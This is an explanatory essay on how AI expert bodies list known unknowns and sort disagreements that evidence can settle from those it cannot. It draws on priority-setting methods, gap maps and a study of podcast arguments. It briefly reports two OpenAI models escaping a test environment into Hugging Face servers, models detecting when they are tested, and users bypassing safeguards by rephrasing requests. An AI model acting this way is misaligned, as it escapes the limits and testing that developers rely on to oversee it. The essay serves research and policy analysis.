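# Known unknowns in AI: how expert bodies list open questions and sort the disagreements that evidence can settle from those it cannot

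## What a known unknown is, and who maps them for AI

Governments that make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on expert bodies to tell them what researchers know about it, what nobody knows yet, and where researchers disagree. For example, nobody yet knows whether AI will do more for people who attack computer systems or for people who defend them, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as uncertain. On the future of jobs, however, the report describes a disagreement among economists. Some expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others argue that widespread automation could lower employment and wages significantly.

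A *known unknown* is a question that people can state but cannot yet answer with confidence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a press briefing in February 2002, although engineers and project planners had used it earlier. An *expert body* is a group that decision-makers appoint to assess evidence for them. It reviews existing findings and judges how much they establish, whereas a research team produces new findings and a campaign argues for a course of action. An *evidence gap* is a known unknown that an expert body has listed along with the missing evidence.

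An entry should state what evidence is missing, because a research funder or a statistics office cannot act on a question alone. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and that these harms are familiar, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports on the latest study by AI100, a panel that Stanford University convenes every five years. According to the article, the FBI put US losses from internet scams and crime at almost $21 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The panel attributes much of the rise to AI, but a total for all internet crime does not by itself show how much of it involved AI.

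### Three cases

An official who reads that a question is unresolved still has to find out why, because the reason affects what to do next.

| Case | AI example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| All sides agree that the question is open | Will AI help cyberattackers or defenders more? | Research and observation; no party has a position to give up |
| The parties disagree, and obtainable evidence would settle it | Has AI already reduced the employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to it? | The same measurements in several countries, over a longer period |
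| The parties disagree, and evidence alone would not settle it, because the dispute rests on values or on the meaning of a word | Should a poorer country adopt AI quickly if that makes it depend on a few foreign firms? | A decision about priorities or, for a word, an agreed definition |

Economists already have data on young workers, but the findings conflict. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United Nations' expert body, cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data showing effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. According to Infobae's account of the AI100 report, the US shortfall had reached 19% by June 2026, measured against workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. A 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic found no additional unemployment in exposed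 occupations, but it did find slower hiring of young workers.

The UN Panel treats the contrast between the two countries as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but two results cannot establish it, because the researchers may have measured different things. The Anthropic finding does not contradict the American shortfall, because employment in programming can fall without unemployment rising if firms hire fewer junior programmers and the graduates take other work. Economists could resolve much of this dispute by using the same measure in both countries and separating hiring from dismissals. They would then know what AI had done to young workers so far, which is a smaller question than how large the effect will eventually be.

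No such study would resolve the argument over fast adoption. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, points out that the Panel warns about the power of a few firms and countries while favouring a rapid spread of AI that those firms would have to help build. He argues that any decision about what counts as an opportunity or a risk reflects political assumptions about the role AI should have in society. Suppose two ministers accept all the Panel's figures, including the estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. They also accept that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease. One minister cares most about patients who could keep their sight this year, and the other about the risk that a foreign supplier could switch off the health service.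 Better estimates of either effect might change their views a little. McNeil's argument is about which subjects are chosen and how they are weighted, and it gives no reason to doubt the figures.

Disputes about words can look just as deep but be resolved much faster. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market. They warn that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently, to cover models that pose risks of large-scale harm. They classify help with a biological weapon as malicious use rather than a systemic risk. A lawyer who works with the EU's sense could well call it systemic while agreeing with them entirely about the danger.

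Some evidence arrives only with the outcome itself. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) recorded that some experts thought a slowdown of AI progress by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. No experiment available that spring could have settled the disagreement, so they had to wait and see. Waiting is a poor method when the outcome in question is a disaster, such as "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A government that waited for direct proof of that risk would get it only when the disaster happened.

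Smaller incidents can provide part of the evidence earlier. According to Infobae, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had left the isolated environment where it was testing them and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models. Nobody had told them to. The incident is good evidence that current systems can overstep the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system.

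Evidence can also arrive too late to inform a decision even when no catastrophe occurs. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so proof of misuse a year later does not help them decide whether to release it. For jobs, the delay could last decades. The Infobae article raises the worry that AI will take over the tasks on which beginners used to learn, and that firms will run short of sound judgement once the people who trained without AI retire. Researchers can study beginners' skills in the meantime, but any shortage will show only after those people have left.

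### The expert bodies and their reports

The first international assessment came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the assessment, and its interim report appeared in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN. They covered only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and set out to identify where scientists agreed and where they held different views or research questions remained open. In the interim report, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major."

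The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second had a writing team of over 30 people and drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. They used evidence published before December 2025 and included evidence gaps in each section to guide future research. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, so a question missing from the second edition has not necessarily been answered.

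The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a standing body with a broader subject. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add thematic briefs where it sees a need. It does not cover military AI. General Assembly records show that member states adopted the resolution without a vote.

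Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries at the UN, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want such a panel's assessment to be attuned to political realities, while scientists want freedom from political influence. The members had little time to balance these demands. They first met on 3 March 2026, and the United Nations (2026) released their Preliminary Report on 1 July, after a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. The next annual report is due for an intergovernmental meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

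The Panel describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, although the General Assembly asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and did not mention disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) hold the Panel to its own description in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They object that it presented a smoothed, broad consensus, although forty experts from different disciplines and regions should be expected to disagree. The criticism is fair overall, but the Panel does record some disputes. It notes that experts differ over whether AI-enabled interference explains certain recent election cases, and that economic forecasts diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks. How much disagreement a group publishes depends partly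 on its rules for approving text.

The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which the Panel cites repeatedly. If both bodies make the same judgement, they may not have reached it independently.

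### The evidence dilemma

One such shared judgement is that governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures that may be hard to remove, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopts the term and stresses that by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make the decision. The Panel acknowledges that governments acting now do so with insufficient scientific grounding, but gives less attention to the damage that premature rules can do.

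The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held, a field study that took a year from first data to publication would describe systems whose successors could already handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long. Faster studies would shorten this lag but not remove it, because developers hold much of the safety data on their own systems, and AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which makes the test results less reliable.

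At the launch of the Preliminary Report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. He went further than the Panel, whose members may not prescribe policy and say they cannot yet draw confident conclusions on several subjects, including labour markets. Their findings show that waiting does harm. Whether it does more harm than a bad rule varies by measure and depends partly on which mistake a government is more willing to risk.

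A list of unknowns is useful because people can act on a gap before anyone fills it. In 2025, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues caution that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs from AI systems by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so the safeguards may not have been enough. But because the companies had stated precisely what they did not know, they could aim their precautions at it. If they had recorded only that the tests found no proof of danger, readers could easily have mistaken this for a finding of safety.

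Governments can use a good list in a similar way. If a question is open and the step under consideration cannot be undone, such as releasing a highly capable open-weight model, they have reason to ask for more caution than an ordinary product would need. If a study could settle a dispute, a ministry can pay for the study and adopt a rule in the meantime, with a set date for review. But ministers who already agree on the facts have little to gain by waiting for the next report to choose between faster adoption and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

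## Drawing up and ranking the list of open questions

To produce a list people can act on, an expert body fixes the scope, reviews the existing evidence, collects candidate questions, checks that each one is unanswered, words it so that a study could answer it, and ranks what is left. The scope comes first because without it members collect more questions than they have time to check. Checking comes before ranking so that they don't vote on questions researchers have already answered.

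Medicine, conservation and social policy each have a procedure with written rules, but none does all six jobs equally well. A body working on AI would therefore do better to combine the three procedures than to copy one.

### Asking the people affected

Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, has helped patients, their carers and clinicians choose questions for health research together. Each project, called a priority setting partnership, covers one condition or area of care and runs for 12 to 18 months. The Alliance's 2023 guide, *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, describes the process.

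A steering group of about 12 people, with equal representation of patients, carers and clinicians, sets the scope. The group sends out an open-ended survey asking people what they want research to answer. It also takes questions from clinical guidelines and from systematic reviews, which use a fixed method to find and assess all the research on a question. The survey replies can be complex and personal. An information specialist picks out the questions, sets aside those the group agrees are outside the scope, and merges similar ones into summary questions.

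The specialist then checks the questions against existing research, which is one of the most laborious stages. A question counts as an "evidence uncertainty" if no reliable and up-to-date systematic review addresses it, or if such a review shows the answer is still uncertain. The specialist also looks for studies already under way. The steering group publishes a form explaining how it checked the questions, and it can remove answered ones before anyone votes. The James Lind Alliance estimates that the specialist's work takes 25 to 30 days in all.

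Patients, carers and clinicians then rank the remaining questions in a survey. The top 20 to 30 go to a one-day workshop, where a smaller group agrees on ten. Researchers who are not clinicians may help at every stage but may not vote, and organisations with significant commercial interests, such as drug companies, may not take part. The specialist keeps a record linking each of the final ten to the original replies.

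The method helps choose questions, but the James Lind Alliance acknowledges that its top tens are usually not worded precisely enough for a funder to use immediately. The way a partnership is run may also affect which questions it chooses. *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership* (Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews about one project, concludes that "process uncertainties" may influence which questions reach the top ten, and recommends that partnerships report these uncertainties too.

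For AI, the check against systematic reviews would need to change. A review that was reliable a year ago may cover only systems that people no longer use, so a body would also have to search recent papers and print the search date beside each question. The Alliance already accepts that systematic reviews are not the best source for every kind of question.

### Collecting, voting and meeting

The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues start with far more questions than they keep, and cut the list by repeated voting. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes several of these exercises. The first produced 100 ecological questions for British policymakers from 1,003 candidates that 654 people helped to supply. The organisers sorted these into 12 themes and invited 39 people from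 government, campaign and conservation groups, and universities to a two-day workshop.

On the first day, policymakers put gold stars on roughly the top tenth of the questions in each theme and silver stars on roughly the next tenth. Questions without a star were dropped, and 188 remained after discussion. On the second day, three groups cut these to 33, 33 and 34. The academics did not vote, but they helped with the wording and pointed out questions that research had already answered.

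A later exercise on global conservation began with 2,291 questions. A vote before the workshop still left 1,655 with at least one vote. Small groups of specialists cut these to 258 on the first day. On the second day, three groups each chose 30 questions and 10 reserves. The full meeting removed eight of the 90 chosen questions, then voted to add 18 of the reserves, making 100.

Another weakness of voting before a workshop is that busy people skip it. *A Collaboratively-Derived Science-Policy Research Agenda* followed the same method. Its 52 participants and at least 83 people they consulted produced 239 questions, but only 29 participants voted in advance. The workshop therefore began with a ranking that reflected the views of just over half the participants.

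Sutherland and colleagues give the most useful rules for wording questions. A question must address an important gap in knowledge and have a factual answer that does not depend on a value judgement. A realistic study must be able to answer it, and it must be small enough for one research team. It must not be a general topic or have "it all depends" as its answer, and it must not invite a yes or no unless it tests a precise statement. If it concerns an intervention, it must name a subject, the intervention and a measurable outcome. These rules would keep the argument about whether a poorer country should adopt AI quickly off a list for research funders, though it still belongs in an expert body's report.

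Groups tend to undo this work because broad questions attract more votes and participants like to merge two narrow questions into one that satisfies both sides. The merged question is less useful to researchers and policymakers. In an exercise on US conservation, participants first set aside questions that a majority thought had failed the criteria, but by the workshop the organisers were treating the criteria as aspirations rather than strict rules. A vague question on a final list may therefore be a compromise between people who wanted different things.

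The organisers also tried to stop well-known people from swaying the vote. In a 2010 exercise to spot neglected threats to nature, participants scored each issue on their own, discussed it together and scored it again. Only the organiser knew who had proposed an issue, and the proposer had to stay silent until two others had spoken. This resembles a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

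### Mapping the studies that exist

An evidence and gap map starts from published research. It is usually a grid with interventions in the rows and outcomes in the columns, and each cell lists the studies that tested that intervention's effect on that outcome. In a map on homelessness, for example, one cell lists studies of whether addiction support helps people keep their housing.

*Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) explains how to make these grids for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews. The team first agrees on the rows and columns with the funder and intended users. This stage is the most important and often the hardest, because everyone wants their own intervention named, but a grid with too many rows is difficult to use. White and colleagues recommend four to six broad headings on each axis, each with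 a few subdivisions. The team then defines which populations, interventions, comparisons, outcomes and types of study to include.

The team then searches several databases and screens each result twice. A map may require screening 15,000 to 30,000 records, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical systematic review. The team tests its coding form on 20 to 30 studies, revises it, and sorts the remaining studies into cells. The map should include studies still in progress, so that funders do not pay for the same work twice. The whole job normally takes three or four people 6 to 12 months.

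Maps show what evidence exists but not its findings, so a question may still be open even when its cell contains many studies. White and colleagues therefore recommend rating the quality of the studies. They also warn about systematic reviews that claim to cover the whole world but include no studies from poorer countries. If the team sorts such a review by its declared scope, the map will show evidence in a cell for poorer countries that should be empty. The same could easily happen with a review of AI in schools if all its trials took place in rich countries.

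An empty cell is also ambiguous, because the search may have missed something. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) collected 93,684 entries on AI and related subjects, matched terms in their titles and abstracts, and examined the 1,370 strongest candidates. It then examined 500 records that the matching would have excluded. This precaution is sensible for AI because people in different fields use different words for the same thing.

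People can use a map to find candidates for the list, but they must then rank them, because even a correct empty cell does not show that anyone needs the missing study. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) sorts 684 federal documents on AI by sector and risk, and compares the result with experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability. Older laws that do not mention AI may protect a vulnerable sector well even if few of these documents cover it. The paper suggests examining this next.

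### How the AI bodies choose their questions

The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven gaps as examples of areas where the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The last column below is an assessment of what closing each gap would require.

| Gap | What the Panel considers missing | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether savings on single tasks add up to gains for the whole economy | Data on new goods and services as well as on costs |
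| Labour market | A clear picture of the effects | Comparable employment data over many years |
| Chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors | How large the risk is, and when it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic | Controlled studies, with limits on what researchers publish |
| Environment | Standard measurement of energy, water, emissions and waste over the whole life of a system | A reporting standard that companies have to follow |
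| Supply chain | Its full impacts, from mining to the disposal of hardware | A narrower question, to begin with |
| Governance instruments | Evidence that they work in practice | Comparisons between places with and without a given rule |
| Individuals and society | How people's use of AI adds up to effects on civic life and social cohesion | Studies that follow the same people for years |

The Panel does not rank the seven, and the chapter that lists them gives no rule for choosing them. They also call for different kinds of evidence. Companies could supply much of the environmental data once governments agreed on a standard, but reporting would not show how AI affects social cohesion over a decade. Only the productivity item comes close to a question that Sutherland and colleagues would accept. The Panel had four months between its first meeting and its report, so it may have had time only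 for examples, but a funder could not use them as a research programme.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists gaps in knowledge in its topical sections, next to the evidence they qualify. These gaps include the shortage of data on AI-enabled crime and uncertainty about how fast capabilities will improve. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, adds that risk management has few quantitative benchmarks.

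They also explain who checks the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Nominees of governments and international organisations, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then review a full draft, and the writers adopt the comments they consider appropriate. A reader can therefore see who had a chance to object to an entry. But this account gives no rule for deciding what counts as a gap or which gaps matter most.

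A committee of eight drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawing on the first International AI Safety Report and the research agendas of companies, government institutes and academics. It sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. After several rounds of comments, the organisers produced a text meant to bring together points of broad consensus. The priorities cover ways to assess the risks of AI systems, to build trustworthy ones, and to monitor and control them after release. One open problem is how to measure risks precisely enough that developers need smaller safety margins.

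Selecting for consensus makes a list easier to publish, but it can remove the questions that matter most. If half the participants think a line of research is vital and half think it is useless, a study showing who was right would be valuable, yet the item may well disappear in the second round of comments. Sutherland's voting method can keep such an item because enough people may star it.

The conference met again in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they added societal resilience as a fourth research area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also sorted the priorities by policy area, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical security, and mental health. On child sexual abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature and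 see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can remove too easily. This entry is unusually helpful to a ministry because it shows that funding for basic research is not the main gap. The contributors also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, come closer to checking whether their questions are unanswered. They reviewed the literature and listed the "capacities" that people governing AI need, along with the open problems in each. They then revised the list through interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. Whenever they added a capacity, they searched two academic databases for its name together with "AI" to find existing work. This is a weaker test than the James Lind Alliance's,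 because searching for one name misses research that uses a different one, but other AI bodies could easily repeat it.

The UN Panel and the Safety Report have members in common, and each also shares members with the Singapore lists. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore text and was in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report. Leslie Teo sits on the UN Panel and contributed to the Singapore work.

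A larger difference from medicine is who takes part. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to both Singapore lists, alongside many researchers who could receive the funding the lists are meant to attract. The employees are worth inviting because they know which problems remain unsolved inside the companies, but they have less reason to favour a question whose answer could delay a product. An AI body could keep their knowledge and reduce the conflict of interest by following the James Lind Alliance. Developers and researchers would help check and word the questions, and officials, funders and people affected by AI would rank them.

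### Turning a vague gap into two questions

The sixth gap on the UN list shows why open questions need careful wording. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes of ethics. It finds that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some include no means of measurement, and others track only inputs. The Panel plans a separate brief on the subject. The question "How effective are governance instruments?" has no single answer, because a law on incident reports and a company's ethics code do different things.

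Laws often require companies to report to a named authority, but researchers do not know whether the authority receives the reports or whether anything happens when it does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies this as a question to study. Answering it requires fieldwork, because the text of a law cannot show what happens in practice.

The table turns the gap into two questions that a research team could take on, one about private developers and one about public agencies.

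| Question | Population | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does a legal duty to report serious incidents within 15 days change what regulators learn? | Developers of general-purpose AI models | The same developers in countries where reporting is voluntary | Of the serious incidents that outsiders discover independently, the share that the developer had reported to the regulator within 15 days |
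| How much does a compulsory impact assessment change the number of wrong decisions? | Public agencies that introduce AI to help decide benefit claims | Agencies that introduce similar systems without an assessment | The share of wrong decisions in a random sample that independent caseworkers re-examine after one year |

Both questions begin with "how much" because a minister would learn very little from a yes or no. Choosing the outcomes took the most thought. The number of incident reports would probably rise after a law came into force even if the number of incidents stayed the same, so the outcome counts only incidents that journalists or researchers found for themselves. This count will still miss any incident that nobody outside the company discovered. For benefit claims, the outcome is the number of wrong decisions, although successful appeals would be easier to count. An impact assessment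 might make claimants more aware that they can appeal, and the extra successful appeals would then make the system look worse because of the safeguard.

Comparing agencies that carry out an assessment with those that don't could mislead if agencies can choose, because the careful ones would volunteer and their better results might have nothing to do with the assessment. A government could avoid this by introducing the requirement in stages and drawing lots to decide which agencies go first.

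Neither study would show how many wrong decisions a government should accept in return for a faster service. Ministers would have to decide that themselves, but they would know what each option involved.

### What an answer would be worth

Votes show which questions people think are important, but not whether answering them would change anyone's decisions. Decision analysts measure this with the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much lower the expected cost of a government's best decision would be if it could learn the truth before deciding.

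Suppose a rule costs 20 and completely prevents a harm that would cost 100. Experts put the probability that the harm is real at 0.3. If the government does nothing, its expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it adopts the rule, the cost is 20 either way. Without more evidence, it should adopt the rule.

Now suppose it could learn the truth in advance. With probability 0.3 the harm is real, and the government pays 20 for the rule. With probability 0.7 the harm is not real, and it pays nothing. Its expected cost falls to 6:

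Value of the answer = 20 − (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0) = 20 − 6 = 14

The answer is worth at most 14, because real studies cost money and can be wrong. A study that cost 15 would not be worth commissioning for this decision alone.

The calculation can rank questions differently from a vote. If the probability of harm were 0.9, the government would adopt the rule without knowing the answer, and the answer would be worth only 2. At 0.01, it would not adopt the rule, and the answer would be worth 0.8. Experts are most uncertain at 0.5, where the answer is worth 10, but the answer is worth most at 0.2, where its value reaches 16. There the rule costs as much as the expected harm, so even a little evidence can change the decision.

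An answer is worth less the later it arrives, and how much less depends on what the government does in the meantime. Suppose both costs are spread evenly over ten years, so the rule costs 2 a year and the harm, if real, costs 10 a year. The government can wait without a rule until the study is finished, or adopt the rule at once and repeal it if the study finds no harm. The table shows how much each course saves compared with keeping the rule for all ten years.

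| Study reports after | Wait without a rule | Adopt the rule and review it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 14 | 14 |
| 2 years | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| 5 years | 2 | 7 |
| 8 years | −5.2 | 2.8 |

Each year of waiting without a rule reduces the value of the answer by 2.4, and after about five years and ten months, waiting is worse than keeping the rule for the full ten years. A year under a provisional rule reduces the value by only 1.4. This supports adopting a rule with a set review date, provided that the rule's costs stop when the government repeals it. If companies had to spend the whole 20 at the start, repeal would save nothing and the study would come too late to help. If the harm happened all at once, as it might after the release of a dangerous open-weight model, waiting without a rule could allow the full 100 of harm before any answer arrived.

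The figures also involve value judgements, because someone has to put illness, lost jobs or a damaged election on the same scale as the cost of a rule. A minister who valued the same harm at 40 would expect to lose 12 by doing nothing, which is less than the cost of the rule, and the answer would be worth only 6. An expert body should therefore publish its assumptions and show how the ranking changes with them. It cannot do this for a thousand questions, but after a vote has reduced them to 20 or 30, even rough figures can show which answers would not affect any decision.

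### Signs of a poor list

Some questions get onto a list because data on them already exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that economists measure AI's savings in existing tasks better than its contribution to new goods and services, and that research on people relies on snapshots such as engagement metrics. Experts who start from such data will ask how many minutes a chatbot saves an office worker, but may never ask what the worker has stopped learning. It is a warning sign if every outcome on a list matches a figure that someone already collects, or if the questions mostly concern countries with good statistics. Open surveys help prevent this because people say what they need to know before anyone looks for data. A team making a gap map can take its rows from the policy measures that governments use or are considering, so that a measure nobody has studied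 still appears as a row of empty cells.

Other gaps exist only for outsiders. A developer can count the accounts it has closed for fraud, while university researchers may have no way of finding out. A check of published reviews would leave this question on the list, although somebody already has the answer or could quickly work it out. An entry is this kind of gap if it would disappear once one company opened its records. A duty to disclose or a right of access for auditors would address it better than a research grant. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the contributors hope that their list will highlight where research needs more transparency and reporting. An expert body could do this routinely by marking each entry as unknown to everyone or known only to developers.

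A mandate can also exclude a question before anyone considers it. The UN Panel may not deal with military AI, and it takes this to exclude chemical and biological misuse in the military domain as well. Yet a model that could help a private group make a pathogen might also help a state laboratory, and much of the science would be the same. The 2025 Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research, so it could not have included either of the two questions about governance instruments. Both state their limits, but someone who reads only the lists may assume that a missing subject is unimportant or settled.

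The James Lind Alliance tells its steering groups to consider what to do with questions outside their scope, because these may still be important. An AI body could print them in an annex, with the reason for leaving each one out and the name of an organisation that is free to take it up.

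## Finding out what a disagreement is about

Some questions stay on a list because experts disagree about the answers. Before a panel asks for more research on one of these questions, it needs to know which part of the argument the experts dispute.

To find the disputed part, a panel can write down each side's conclusion, list the claims that support it (its *premises*), and look for premises that conflict. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) sorts premises into five types, and the September 2026 version uses them to analyse arguments about AI from a long-running podcast. The examples in the table are invented.

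| Type of premise | What it claims | Example | What can help when people dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | Something is or was the case | Firms hire fewer junior programmers than they did in 2022 | Measurement |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Fewer people will have paid work in 2040 than today | New evidence as it comes in |
| Causal claim | One thing produces, prevents or changes another | Retraining gets dismissed workers back into jobs | Research, especially tests on which rival explanations predict different results |
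| Definition | Something falls under a word | A person with two hours of work a week counts as employed | Translation, in which each side explains what it means by the word |
| Evaluation | Something is good or bad | It is acceptable for some workers to lose out if most people gain | Reframing or negotiation |

Reframing means showing people that a policy also serves values they already hold. Negotiation can end in a compromise or in a new policy that satisfies both sides.

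Forecasts and causal claims are easy to confuse. "Unemployment will double by 2035" is a forecast because it gives no reason. "Cheap AI leads firms to dismiss staff" is a causal claim. In the 2025 version of the paper, Truong and colleagues found that forecasts about AI destroying humanity almost always rested on unstated causal claims and definitions. When a forecast is disputed, a panel should therefore ask each side for its reasons, which may include a causal claim that researchers can test now.

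### From interviews to root disagreements

The arguments come from the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which guests talk about AI and other subjects, typically for two to three hours. Truong and colleagues used 491 of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and did most of the analysis with language models.

The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately extracted each guest's conclusions and premises and linked these into a *reasoning chain* showing which premises lead to which conclusion. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the summary and produced the final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and a typical chain had five premises.

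People rarely state all their premises, so the models also filled in missing ones. The method assumes that each speaker is trying to be coherent, but not that the speaker is sincere or correct. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligent AI safe for ever would be like writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He concluded that the problem is effectively unsolvable. That conclusion follows only if nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, so the models added that premise and marked it as implicit.

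Next, the models sorted the conclusions by topic and marked each as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. The team chose three topics for closer study: existential risk (here, the risk that AI wipes out humanity), jobs, and human relationships, including companionship with AI. For each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person.

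The models then classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions. Someone can believe both that AI will destroy call-centre jobs and that it will make doctors more productive, so a pessimist who makes the first claim doesn't disagree with an optimist who makes the second. On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs were real disagreements, compared with 37% of 2,358 pairs on jobs and 26% of 1,030 on relationships. In most pairs on jobs and relationships, the two speakers had opposite attitudes but compatible conclusions. This test takes little effort, and a panel could apply it before recording that experts disagree.

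For each real disagreement, the models searched for premises that made incompatible claims about the same thing. Two statements that something might happen did not count as incompatible. In 95 pairs, the models found no conflicting premises, even though the conclusions had seemed incompatible.

Finally, they separated root disagreements from derivative ones. A *root disagreement* is a disputed premise that would stay disputed even if the parties settled everything else. A *derivative disagreement* would disappear if they settled a root. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments. The disagreement about gradual progress was a root, and four others derived from it, including whether developers can improve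 safety step by step. The other two roots were whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether society's past success in countering new technologies is relevant to a risk that allows no second chance.

### What the speakers disagreed about

A simple count of root disagreements would mislead, because speakers use some types of premise more than others. If 40% of the premises in two arguments are facts, about 40% of the conflicts should concern facts even if speakers are no more likely to dispute facts than other premises. Truong and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with this expected share, or base rate.

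In the table, the first figure is the share of roots and the second is the base rate, both in per cent. The brackets contain a 95% interval for the difference between them, in percentage points. Where the interval includes zero, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships and companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1 / 28.6 (+6.4 to +16.9) | 37.8 / 29.0 (+0.4 to +17.3) | 42.3 / 24.0 (+3.3 to +33.5) |
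| Forecast | 25.7 / 10.7 (+11.1 to +19.0) | 47.8 / 18.9 (+18.4 to +40.2) | 10.7 / 12.1 (−7.9 to +7.0) |
| Current fact | 19.0 / 38.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) | 7.5 / 33.8 (−32.8 to −21.1) | 6.9 / 34.2 (−32.6 to −21.4) |
| Evaluation | 11.1 / 16.6 (−7.9 to −2.7) | 6.7 / 15.8 (−12.5 to −4.9) | 29.6 / 25.6 (−8.8 to +17.2) |
| Definition | 4.0 / 5.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) | 0.2 / 2.5 (−4.0 to −0.7) | 10.4 / 4.1 (−1.1 to +16.7) |

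The intervals are wide despite the large number of pairs because the pairs are not independent. The existential risk results, for instance, come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so one unusual argument can appear in about a hundred pairs. The team allowed for this by resampling the conclusions 2,000 times.

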